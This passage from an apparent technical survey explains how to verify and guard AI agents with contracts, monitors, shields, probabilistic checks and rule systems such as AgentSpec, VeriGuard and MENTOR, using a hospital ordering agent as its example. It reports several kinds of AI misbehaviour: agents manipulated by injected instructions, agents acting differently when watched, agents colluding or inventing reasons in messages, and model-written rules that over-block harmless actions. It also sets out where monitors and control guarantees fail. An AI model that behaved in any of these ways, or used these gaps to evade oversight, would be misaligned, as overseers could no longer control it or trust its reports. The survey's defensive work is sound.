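This assumption is much weaker than requiring correct estimates. Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and pointing further right. The assumption allows the network to place the aircraft on the centre line or to report that it is heading straight, because the controller still turns left after either mistake. It does not allow both mistakes at once, because the controller would then go straight.

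At run time the system has no access to the aircraft's true position, so the researchers also derived a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. This version has far fewer states than M₁. With three ranges for position, it has 7 states and M₁ has 99. With 101 ranges, it has 301 states and M₁ has 92,709, and the program took 82 seconds to derive the assumption.

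The basic rule also requires a proof that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible. They propose a monitor that compares the network's estimates with the assumption and aborts when the network violates it. In a model of the monitored system, the aircraft never broke either safety rule. The chance that the monitor had aborted approached 1 as the run grew longer, but more slowly for a more accurate network. The aircraft is safe in this model partly because it eventually stops, which is acceptable on a taxiway but wouldn't be in flight.

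Proving the hospital's spending rule requires no assumption about the language model, but proving the supply rule requires the strong assumption that the model will eventually propose ordering saline, because the software cannot order it otherwise.

### A theorem for teams of agents

Gopinath's main theorem extends compositional proof to hierarchies of any depth, such as a team of agents that is itself one member of a larger team. The basic unit is an "object", which has five parts:

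- a state, such as the amount an agent has spent
- an invariant that the state must always satisfy
- a law that limits how the state may change in one step, called a "tick"
- a vote, which accepts or refuses each proposed tick
- inner moves, which are changes the object makes by itself between ticks

A "clock" connects several objects, called its children. It ticks only if every child votes for its part of the change and the change satisfies the clock's own rule about the children's joint state. The clock may also let one child tick alone. For the hospital's two agents, the rule would be S₁ + S₂ ≤ 10,000, and the clock could let the pharmacy agent place an order alone whenever the new total stays within that limit. A clock and its children together form an object, which can be a child of another clock.

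The theorem requires a local proof about each part of the hierarchy. Every object at the bottom must refine its specification, preserve its invariant in its inner moves, and vote only for changes that obey its law and preserve that invariant. Every clock must refine its specification, and its rule must still hold after every tick and inner move that its children's specifications permit. If all these proofs succeed, the whole hierarchy refines the specification at the top.

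The proof works upwards from the bottom. Once every child of a clock has a proof, the clock and its children together count as one proved object, and the argument repeats one level higher. At each level, the engineers need only the specifications of the immediate children, not their internal workings, which keeps the proof manageable. Lean has checked the theorem.

One of Gopinath's examples shows how much depends on the rule given to the clock. Two agents share a budget of 10, and a supervisor signs only totals of at most 5. One agent spends 2, the other receives permission to act alone, and the supervisor signs the total of 2. The second agent then spends 6. The clock allows this because the new total of 8 is within the budget, and nobody asks the supervisor, who would have refused. The theorem holds for this team, but the signed record still shows 2, so anyone who took the signature as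 approval of the current total would be mistaken.

The theorem also doesn't ensure that the team gets anything done. A joint tick needs every vote, so one uncooperative agent can block it. The supervisor can withdraw an agent's permission to act alone only if the supervisor's own voting rule accepts that change, and the engineers have to prove separately that it does.

The largest gap is between the model and a working system. Gopinath proposes a network of Lean checkers that would verify each change as it happens, but has not proved that any real implementation follows the model. Such a proof would have to show that messages reach the intended component at the intended tick, that the system recovers correctly from interruptions, and that every relevant effect passes through the checked boundary. It would also have to show that the system carries out the same change it checked. If the hospital's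 software approves an order at 500 dollars and the catalogue price rises to 700 before the order goes out, the system will send an order that the proof does not cover.

### Combining test scores

Most evidence about today's AI systems consists of test results, and some researchers want to combine those too. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) presents the Composable Assurance Framework, which attaches a machine-readable record to each dataset, model and tool. Each record contains a property, the method used to measure it, the result and the conditions. A "composition calculus" then computes records for the combined system.

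Despite their name, these rules combine evidence rather than proofs. Some are ordinary arithmetic. If 95% of 8,000 documents are accurate and someone adds 2,000 documents of which 80% are accurate, the merged collection is 92% accurate. Others are only rules of thumb. For two models that vote on an answer, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests using the lower score as a conservative estimate for the pair. That estimate can be too high. If the scores are the fractions of inputs that each model handles correctly, both models might be right on only 40% of inputs, and the pair would score 0.4 if a split vote counts as a failure.

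Under another rule, a chatbot counts as "truthful" if its data is accurate and it usually retrieves the right documents. Such a chatbot could still misquote what it retrieves. A proof rule would have to exclude these cases, but Zhao gives no theorem that does so. The framework is more convincing as a way to track evidence. In one example, it blocks or reverses a deployment when a measured error rate passes a limit.

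### What contracts leave out

Assume-guarantee rules are sound, so when a correct set of contracts gives a wrong prediction, the cause is usually something the contracts omit. Shared resources are a common example. Suppose each of two ordering agents guarantees that its wards will receive 80 boxes of gloves tomorrow, assuming the supplier has 100 in stock. If the supplier does have 100, each guarantee holds when only one agent orders, but when both order, one of them gets only 20 boxes.

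The engineers can fix this by including the stock in the model, so that each agent's contract states how many boxes it leaves for the other, but they first have to realise that the agents share it. Computers have many shared resources that are less obvious, such as memory, network capacity and the number of requests a database will accept per minute. Gopinath's theorem similarly requires any effect that reaches beyond a team to appear in the team's interface or pass through a check at its boundary.

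Language models pose a different problem because nobody knows how to formally state some of the assumptions that other components need to make about them. TaxiNet's assumption could be derived because the network had at most 303 distinct outputs. An agent that reads free text from another agent might need to assume that the messages are not misleading, and there is no formula for that. Păsăreanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* lists assumptions for language models as future work, with a question mark.

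*Toward Safe LLM Agents* likewise found no study with a general method for combining proofs about arbitrary arrangements of agents. It also points to failures, such as collusion and cascading errors, that checks on individual agents can miss and that matter more in large groups. For now, the hospital would do best to have its agents exchange typed messages, such as an item and a quantity, that ordinary software can check against the stock database. The hospital can then write contracts about the messages without describing what either model understands.

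### Two secure programs that leak when joined

Some properties can hold for every part but fail for the whole, even when the contracts omit nothing. The rules above concern single runs, but secrecy is often a hyperproperty, a property that compares several runs. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy a secrecy property called generalised noninterference while the system formed by connecting them does not.

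For example, let s be 1 if a certain patient is in the hospital and 0 if not. Two programs exchange random numbers over a private channel, and each publishes one word.

- Program 1 knows s. It chooses k at random from 0 and 1, sends k to Program 2, and receives r. It then publishes whether s + k + r is odd or even.
- Program 2 chooses r at random from 0 and 1, sends r to Program 1, and receives k. It then publishes whether k + r is odd or even.

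Each program is secure by itself. Whatever s and r are, k makes Program 1's sum equally likely to be odd or even, so its output reveals nothing about them. In the same way, r hides k in Program 2's output. But anyone who sees both outputs learns s, because the two sums differ by s, so the words differ exactly when the patient is there.

Each security proof assumed that the number arriving from outside could take any value, independently of the program's own random choice. Connecting the programs rules out the runs in which they have different values for k and r, but the secrecy of the pair depended on those runs.

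McCullough's remedy was a stricter property called restrictiveness, which still holds when systems that satisfy it are connected. The hospital's formula for watched and unwatched days, which ties an agent's actions to its ordinary inputs, can also hold for a connected pair of agents. It does if each agent satisfies it, the notes between them count as ordinary inputs, and every note takes at least one step to arrive. If two runs have had the same ordinary inputs from outside so far, the notes have also been the same, so each agent acts the same way in both runs at the next step. This is the induction behind the circular rule, applied to pairs of runs. Program 1 would have failed a similar formula for s before it was connected to anything, because its output changes with s when k and r are fixed.

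## Checking and blocking actions while the system runs

The proofs so far are complete before the agent places its first order, but some of their assumptions can fail later. A supplier may charge more than the recorded price, or someone may connect a program that the model leaves out. The hospital can also check the agent's actions as it runs and block any that would break a rule.

### A monitor for the stop rule

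The repaired stop rule, G (stop → (¬order W restart)), forbids orders between a stop command and the next restart. A monitor, which reads the agent's actions as they occur, needs only three states to check this rule if the record contains one event at a time:

| Current state | Next state after "stop" | Next state after "order" | Next state after "restart" | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
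| Running | Halted | Running | Running | not yet known |
| Halted | Halted | Violated | Running | not yet known |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | violated |

The monitor starts in Running. As it reads the record "order, stop, restart, order, stop, order", its state after each event is Running, Halted, Running, Running, Halted and then Violated. Other events, such as stock checks, leave its state unchanged. The monitor never has to reread the record.

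In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) defines the verdict as "satisfied" if every infinite continuation of the record obeys the rule, "violated" if none does, and "not yet known" otherwise. A definite verdict is permanent because each new event only narrows the set of possible runs. The stop rule's monitor never outputs "satisfied", since another stop command followed by an order is always possible.

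Software can construct a monitor from any LTL formula. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) explains that, in the worst case, the monitor's number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. This growth is unlikely to be a problem for short rules like the hospital's.

### Which rules a monitor can check

The possible verdicts depend on the rule. In the table below, p U q ("p until q") is like p W q but also requires q to happen eventually.

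| Rule | Formula | Possible verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No order between a stop command and a restart | G (stop → (¬order W restart)) | violated, not yet known |
| At least one saline order | F order(saline) | satisfied, not yet known |
| No order until a manager gives approval, which must eventually come | ¬order U approval | satisfied, violated, not yet known |
| The supply rule | G (request(i) → F order(i)) | not yet known |

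Bollig calls a rule monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would produce a definite verdict. Every safety property is monitorable. If no continuation breaks the rule, the verdict is already "satisfied". If some continuation breaks it, then by the definition of a safety property the violation shows after finitely many steps.

The supply rule is not monitorable. No finite record can refute it, because it is a liveness property, or confirm it, because the agent might ignore the next request forever. If the rule includes the 24-hour deadline, a monitor can report each late order.

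*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues against judging the record as if the run had ended, because a monitor has observed only the beginning of a longer run. Any waiting request would then count as a violation, so the hospital's monitor would raise an alarm every time a ward submitted a request.

A monitor's verdicts also depend on what it can observe. Suppose a supplier charges more than the recorded price, and the monitor reads only the ledger and the bank statements. If a statement arrives every evening, the monitor detects the overcharge within a day. If statements always arrive but have no deadline, it detects the overcharge eventually, but nobody can say how soon. If no statement ever arrives, an overcharged day and a correct one leave identical records, so no monitor can distinguish them. Bollig illustrates each case with small systems.

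Some rules, such as the rule that an agent must act the same whether or not anyone is watching, can only be checked by comparing records of different runs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) shows how to monitor many such rules by storing earlier records and comparing new ones with them. One record a day for a year gives 66,430 pairs to compare. The method saves memory by storing the shared beginnings of records only once.

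A single pair of records that disagree refutes the hospital's rule, but agreeing pairs cannot prove it, however many there are. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (2019) gives an example in which two records agree and a third differs from both at its first step. In practice, most of the hospital's pairs would be uninformative, because the ordinary inputs on two real days soon differ, and the rule stops applying once they do. The weaker rule, that any behaviour possible on a watched day must also be possible on an unwatched day, is even harder to check, because records alone cannot refute it. An unwatched day with the same behaviour might still come.

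### From a monitor to a shield

A monitor that reads completed actions reports a violation only after it has happened. To prevent violations, the ordering software must check each action before carrying it out. For the stop rule, it can give each proposed action to the monitor and refuse any that would move the monitor to Violated. A component that checks and blocks actions this way is called a reference monitor. *VIGIL* (2026), a system for enforcing rules on AI agents, defines it as a trusted component that nothing can bypass and that aborts any action that violates the policy.

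Checking only one step ahead sometimes reveals a danger too late to avoid it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The paper's solution is a shield, a component that blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation. Bloem and others had already proposed shields for ordinary systems, and this paper adapted them to agents that learn by trial and error.

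The shield comes from solving a game between the agent and its environment. In each round, the agent chooses an action and the environment then chooses the worst outcome that the model allows. The agent wins if it never enters an unsafe state. A program can find W, the set of states from which the agent can always win, as follows:

1. Start with the set of all safe states.
2. Remove every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome outside the set.
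3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining set is W.

The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in W, so a system that starts in W stays in W. The agent always has an allowed action, because step 2 would have removed any state that had none. This holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, as in the original proof of the spending rule.

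Suppose the hospital's suppliers may add a surcharge of up to 10% to the listed price. The hospital has spent 6,800 dollars today, and the agent proposes an order listed at 3,000. The order could cost 3,300 and bring the total to 10,100, so the shield blocks it. In general, when the hospital has spent T dollars, the shield allows an order with listed price c only if

T + 1.1c ≤ 10,000.

At T = 6,800, the highest listed price it allows is 2,909.09 dollars.

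In this version of the game, every safe state is in W, because the agent can always keep the total unchanged by ordering nothing. The removal step matters if surcharges arrive later. Suppose the supplier charges 3,000 dollars at once and bills the surcharge later that day in two instalments of up to 150 dollars each. Immediately after the order, the total is 9,800, so a check of the next state alone would allow it. The game gives a different result:

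- The first round of removals eliminates the state "9,950 spent, one instalment to come". Even if the agent orders nothing more, the total could reach 10,100.
- The second round eliminates "9,800 spent, two instalments to come", because the next instalment could lead to the state that has just gone.

The order would lead to a state outside W, so the shield blocks it while the total is still 6,800.

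Alshiekh and colleagues work through a similar problem with a water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Their shield blocks any attempt to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could then add six litres and fill the tank.

They also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far could then cause a violation, so any shield that allowed the action would lose the guarantee.

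This guarantee depends on the model of the environment including everything that could really happen. If a supplier adds 12% instead of 10%, an allowed order of 2,909.09 dollars costs 3,258.18 and takes the total to 10,058.18. The model can otherwise be crude, but a more cautious model makes the shield block more orders.

A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the agent replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, and the agent works without any information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank several actions so that the shield can pick the first safe one. The hospital's agent could rank the 3,000-dollar order first and a smaller order second.

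Shielding has since become easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents tools that compute a shield from a model and a safety property, then hide unsafe actions from the agent throughout training. In one test, an agent crossed a slippery floor beside lava, and the more risk the researchers allowed, the closer the shield let the agent get to the lava. In another test, in a hostile environment, a shield that allowed no risk left the agent free to focus on its task. Shields that allow some risk need a probability for each outcome, whereas the hospital's shield needs only a list of possible outcomes.

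### Rules for language-model agents

Building a complete game for a language-model agent with many tools is hard, so many systems use simpler rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing them. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the model reconsider.

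Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave one, a coding agent, 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. The paper reports that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions, but this matches its counts only if two categories are left out because the agent's code did not contain the flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

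The second agent controlled a robot. The rules stopped it from carrying out any of the hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without them, it carried out as many as 79% of the tasks in some hazardous categories. The rules also reduced its success rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%, a drop of about one thirteenth. The third agent drove a simulated car, and the rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios that had previously led to one.

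These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers wrote the rules for risks they already knew were in the tests. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87.26% of the risky code, about 71% of the robot hazards and five of the eight driving violations. One of o1's rules banned the robot from pouring anything, including water onto a houseplant.

AgentSpec runs a rule's check without proof that the check is correct. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds such a proof. A language model writes a policy function, which decides whether to allow an action, together with a precondition P and a postcondition Q. A verifier then tries to prove the statement {P} function {Q}, which means that if P holds before the function runs, Q holds afterwards. For the spending rule, P could be that T and c are not negative, and Q that the function returns "allow"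 only if T + 1.1c ≤ 10,000. If the proof fails, the language model uses the verifier's error report to revise its work.

When the agent runs, a language model also reads the agent's data and extracts the values that the policy function needs. The proof does not cover this step. If the model reads $3,000 as $300, the function will apply the policy correctly to the wrong number and allow an order that should have been blocked. The hospital's typed actions avoid this problem for the spending rule, because the price is already a number in a fixed field.

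Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on attacks that try to manipulate agents, for example through malicious instructions in the data they read. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time without a defence and never with VeriGuard. A simpler defence, in which a language model checked whether each action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack rate reached zero before they added formal verification, so this benchmark doesn't show how much the proofs contribute.

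The clearer advantage was in useful work. Agents completed 63.3% of their tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% with the simpler defence. Much depended on what happened after VeriGuard detected a violation:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
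| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call, explain, and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

The explanation helps because an agent that learns only that an action failed may keep trying it. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) combines explanations with a shield. A language model translates a written manual into temporal-logic rules, and a program solves the resulting game. In each state, the solution marks the unsafe actions and those that make progress on an unfinished duty. For example, one manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking a train. If the agent tries to book first, MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check.

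MENTOR also refuses the agent's "done" action while a duty remains open. This is a sensible way to handle "eventually" rules, because "done" ends the run and completes the record. But MENTOR cannot make the agent fulfil the duty, and the run still ends once the agent reaches its call limit.

Anand and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it correctly in all five attempts. On four sets of tasks, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate by 14 to 27 percentage points, though the rate on retail tasks reached only 40%. On one set, the open-weight model Gemma 4 succeeded on 51% of tasks by itself, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. Each figure has a standard error of 7 points, so MENTOR's lead over AgentSpec there could be partly due to chance. The translation of the manual may also contain mistakes, in which case MENTOR enforces the wrong rule.

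### A proof for every action the model could choose

A rule protects the hospital only if the agent framework, the software that runs the agent, enforces the verdict. Moon and Varshney's containment theorem is about this framework.

The theorem relates two descriptions of the software. For the hospital, the abstract description could store only the ledger total L and accept an order of price c if L + c ≤ 10,000. The concrete description could store a list of the day's orders and add up their prices whenever a new order arrives. A state of one matches a state of the other if L equals the sum of the list. The theorem requires four proofs:

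- The abstract description obeys the policy for every possible sequence of typed actions.
- The two starting states match. Here L is zero and the list is empty.
- Whenever the concrete description takes a step from a matching state, the abstract one can take a step with the same action. The new states match, and so do the external effects, such as sending an order or refusing it.
- If the abstract step obeys the policy, the matching concrete step does too.

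Every step of the concrete description therefore obeys the policy. For any concrete run, the starting states match and the third condition gives a matching abstract step for each concrete step, so there is an abstract run with exactly the same actions. By the first condition, that abstract run obeys the policy at every step. By the last condition, the concrete run does too.

In a working system, the engineers have to establish separately that every external effect passes through the typed actions. Moon and Varshney recommend placing the framework inside a sandbox, which restricts what the whole program can reach.

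The theorem was applied to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, using an interface with four types of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny checked each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, and each run of the whole process used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

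The experiments also exposed a weakness in the specifications. In one variant, the model that wrote the safety properties had access to the program's code. It identified a template field that did not fit the program and left it unused, so the corresponding safety rule held vacuously. Three automatic checks of the specification's quality missed the problem. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen.

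The proof covers a mathematical model of the framework, not every detail of the running Python program. It leaves out timing and programs that run at the same time. This matters for the hospital because two simultaneous orders can break the spending rule. PocketFlow is also much simpler than the frameworks most companies use. Larger interfaces need more proof cases, and nobody has yet shown how well the method scales to them.

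The strength of the result depends mostly on how narrow the interface is. The hospital's agent has only three kinds of action, so a policy can refer to items, prices and recipients. If the agent could run any program it wrote, enforcing the policy would require determining what each program does, which no procedure can do in every case.

### What blocking costs

Because the shield is cautious, it blocks some useful orders. If the supplier of the 3,000-dollar order had added no surcharge, the total would have been 9,800 dollars and the order would have been harmless. If that order was for saline, blocking it may also make the agent miss the deadline in the supply rule. The hospital could lose fewer useful orders by asking suppliers for a binding price before ordering, which would remove the uncertainty.

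Missing context also causes false alarms. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) compares its system, which tracks where data came from, with one that classifies each action by its current description. The second system wrongly blocked harmless emails, chat messages and checkouts because it put them in the same class as sending data outside. One test action creates a calendar entry containing a name and an eight-digit number, and nothing in the entry shows where the number came from.

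The hospital's records rule has this problem too. A number in a note to a supplier might be a catalogue code or a patient's identifier. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that enforcing rules that depend on earlier actions requires reliable records of where data came from. With such records, the ordering software could block notes that contain data from the patient database and allow the rest.

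Simple checks add little delay. AgentSpec took about 3 milliseconds to evaluate a check for the coding agent, whose average run lasted 25.4 seconds. At that speed, checking the hospital's 200 daily orders would take less than a second in total. Human review is much slower. If the rules sent 20 orders a day to a manager who spent three minutes on each, the reviews would take an hour, and an urgent order might have to wait until the manager was free.

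When a guard has to use AI, Bloomfield and Rushby propose placing simpler guards around it, ending with conventional software that engineers can verify. For the records rule, a language model could judge whether a note identifies a patient, while ordinary software limits the note's length and allows only approved recipients. The outer guard would limit how much a mistake by the inner one could reveal, though it would not catch every leak.

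No arrangement of action filters can enforce honesty in general. MENTOR, for example, checks an agent's tool calls but cannot ensure that what the agent writes to people is correct. Filters have this limit because their output depends only on the record they read. Suppose two agents each tell the finance office that they chose a supplier for its fast delivery. The first is telling the truth, but the second chose at random and invented the reason. If the two records are otherwise identical, a deterministic filter must either block both messages, including the honest one, or allow both, including the dishonest one.

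## Calculating the chance of a violation in an uncertain environment

The hospital's shield blocks an order if any outcome in its model, however unlikely, could lead to a violation. The alternative is to calculate how likely a violation is and decide whether to accept the risk.

### Probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking does this calculation on a Markov decision process, where each outcome of a choice has a probability. The requirement becomes a formula that contains a number:

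P<0.001 [F overspend]

This means "the chance of ever overspending is below 0.001". That chance depends on the agent's choices. If engineers know exactly how the agent chooses in every state, they can build those choices into the model, which leaves a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices. Nobody knows this for a language model, so the verifier computes the worst case over all possible ways of choosing.

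Suppose the agent has three orders left to place today, and the budget can cover one late surcharge but not two. For each order the agent picks Supplier A, which adds a surcharge 1% of the time, or Supplier B, which adds one 2% of the time. The verifier gives the state "two surcharges" the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then repeatedly updates each state's value. For each choice available in that state, it multiplies the probability of each outcome by that outcome's current value and adds the results. It keeps the largest sum as the state's new value.

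| Orders left | Worst-case chance with no surcharge yet | Worst-case chance after one surcharge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| 3 | 0.1184% | 5.88% |

The figure for three orders and no surcharge is 0.02 × 3.96% + 0.98 × 0.04% = 0.1184%. This is just above 0.1%, so the formula is false. If the ordering software allowed only Supplier A, the figure would be about 0.03% and the formula would be true. The result covers any agent, as in the original proof of the spending rule.

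Many models have no fixed number of steps, so the verifier repeats the calculation until the values almost stop changing. These values rise towards the true chance of a violation, so stopping early makes the system look safer than it is. A sound tool also calculates a second set of values that fall towards the true chance from above, and stops when the two sets are nearly equal.

### Misread prices over a year

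Suppose suppliers quote prices in free text and a language model copies each price into a typed order. The model misreads 1 price in 1,000, and a separate check catches 99% of the misreadings.

- For one order, the chance of an uncaught error is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.
- For a day of 200 orders, it is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^200, or about 0.2%.
- For a year of 73,000 orders, it is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^73,000, or about 52%.

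The check would have to miss no more than about 1 in 73,000 misreadings, instead of 1 in 100, to bring the yearly chance of a violation below 0.001 with the same model reading the prices.

The hospital probably doesn't know the error rate exactly. If the true rate could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, the yearly chance of a violation lies between 31% and 77%, and the hospital should plan for 77%. Verifiers can handle such ranges directly, using models that give each probability as an interval.

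These figures also depend on two independence assumptions. The first is that errors on different orders are unrelated. Suppose instead that uncaught errors come ten at a time, whenever a supplier changes its price format, but the yearly average stays the same. The chance of at least one error in a year then falls to about 7%, but each incident involves ten wrong prices.

The other assumption, which is more dangerous to get wrong, is that the check works as well on the prices the model misreads as on any others. If the check is a second copy of the same model, it may misread the same prices. If it catches only half of the misreadings, the chance of an uncaught error rises to 9.5% a day, and at least one such error in a year is almost certain.

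### A certificate for a probability

The iteration needs a list of states, which may be too long to store or even infinite. A supermartingale certificate avoids the list. It is a quantity V that has a value in every state and meets three conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state, whatever the agent chooses, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value.

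The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of V. If the system runs for n steps but is frozen as soon as it enters an unsafe state, condition 3 ensures that the average of V at the end is no higher than its starting value. Let p be the chance that the system has reached an unsafe state by then. Runs that reached one contribute at least p × 1 to the average, and the other runs contribute at least zero. So p is at most the average, which is at most the starting value. This is true for every n, so the bound holds however long the system runs.

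Suppose the hospital's stock of saline rises by one case a day with probability 2/3 and falls by one case with probability 1/3. The unsafe state is an empty storeroom. Let V = (1/2)^k when there are k cases. V is never negative, and it equals 1 when k is 0. Its average after one day is

2/3 × (1/2)^(k+1) + 1/3 × (1/2)^(k−1) = (1/3 + 2/3) × (1/2)^k = (1/2)^k,

which is exactly its current value. If the hospital starts with ten cases, the chance of ever running out is at most 1/1,024, just under 0.001. The model has infinitely many states, but anyone can check this certificate with one line of algebra.

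The certificate works only if the stock has no upper limit. Suppose the storeroom holds only 20 cases and the hospital turns away any more. A full storeroom then either stays full or loses a case, so the average of V after a day is 4/3 of its current value, and condition 3 fails. No other certificate can prove a bound below 1 either, because twenty bad days in a row will empty even a full storeroom, and such a streak is certain to come if the system runs forever. The hospital has to set a time limit and bound, for example, the chance of running out this year.

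Finding a suitable V is much harder than checking one. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), a plan for a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes training neural networks as certificates when writing one by hand is infeasible. A small checker can then test whether a network meets the three conditions.

### When several models fit the evidence

The calculations so far rely on one model of the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how to limit the risk of an action when several models ("theories") fit the evidence. They assume that one theory is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' risk estimates can hide a danger that only the correct theory predicts. Acting on the highest estimate is safe, but lets a far-fetched theory rule out almost any action. They therefore use the highest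 estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

Plausibility here is a theory's posterior probability. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts each observation. Suppose the hospital has three theories about a new supplier:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the next order causes harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | 90% | 0.1% |
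| Careless | 9.5% | 1% |
| Fraudulent | 0.5% | 30% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is about 0.3%. If the hospital blocks orders with a risk above 1%, a guardrail that uses this average allows the order, but one that uses the highest plausible estimate blocks it if a theory with a posterior of 0.5% counts as plausible.

We rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, a theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those kept. The highest estimate among them is then never below the true risk. If the true theory had a prior of 10% and the hospital wants 99% confidence, α must be below 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The fraud theory easily passes this cut-off,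 so the bound on the risk is 30%.

The proof uses a supermartingale W, defined as 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. An observation z multiplies W by q(z)/p(z), where p(z) is the probability the true theory gave to z, and q(z) is the average probability given by all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. The average of this factor under the true probabilities p(z) is the sum of the q(z), which is at most 1, so W never rises on average. By the same argument as for V, the chance that W ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If W never grows that much, the true theory's posterior stays above δ times its prior, so the theory always passes the cut-off.

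Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for observations that are independent samples from unchanging conditions. Once it has enough data, the hospital can use the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and estimated harm, and that theory's estimate will be at least as high as the true risk. However, the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

One experiment tested guardrails in a simple game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns, in which too high a reward causes an explosion. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average estimate.

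Even when given the true theory, a guardrail that accepted a 10% risk on each turn still allowed many explosions, because a 10% risk taken 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Similarly, if the hospital accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm on each of 200 orders a day, the chance of harm is about 18% a day, so it needs a limit on the total risk as well as on the risk of each order.

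The theorem's hardest condition is that the list must include the true theory. If somebody has hacked the supplier's price feed and no theory covers this, the theorem does not guarantee the 30% bound. The hospital also needs a lower limit on the true theory's prior to choose α. Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to calculate the posteriors efficiently, how to limit overcaution, and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in a neural network that estimates the risk.

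### Learning a model from the agent's behaviour

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard, builds the model from recordings of the agent's runs. It reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination of facts leads to another. In one example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps from the starting state, so the model gives that step a probability of about 17%. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, uses the resulting Markov chain to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and ProbGuard intervenes if this chance falls below a threshold.

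Wang and Wei tested the system on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Response | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent if its chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent if its chance of staying safe is below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent if its chance of staying safe is below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

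Stopping the agent at the strict threshold prevented most of the harm but also most of the useful work. Warnings were a much better compromise, though about one task in seven still involved unsafe behaviour.

They also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. The longest warning came 38.66 seconds before the event, at a threshold of 70%, but that threshold also produced a false alarm on every safe drive in the test. At 50%, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 30%, there were no false alarms, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, the shortest of which is too late to do anything.

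The learned probabilities are also rough. Wang and Wei used 30 recorded runs per task or scenario. They calculated that an estimate within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, would need at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks, and in some cases far more. The hospital wants to know whether a risk is below 0.1%, so even an error of 10 points would be far too large.

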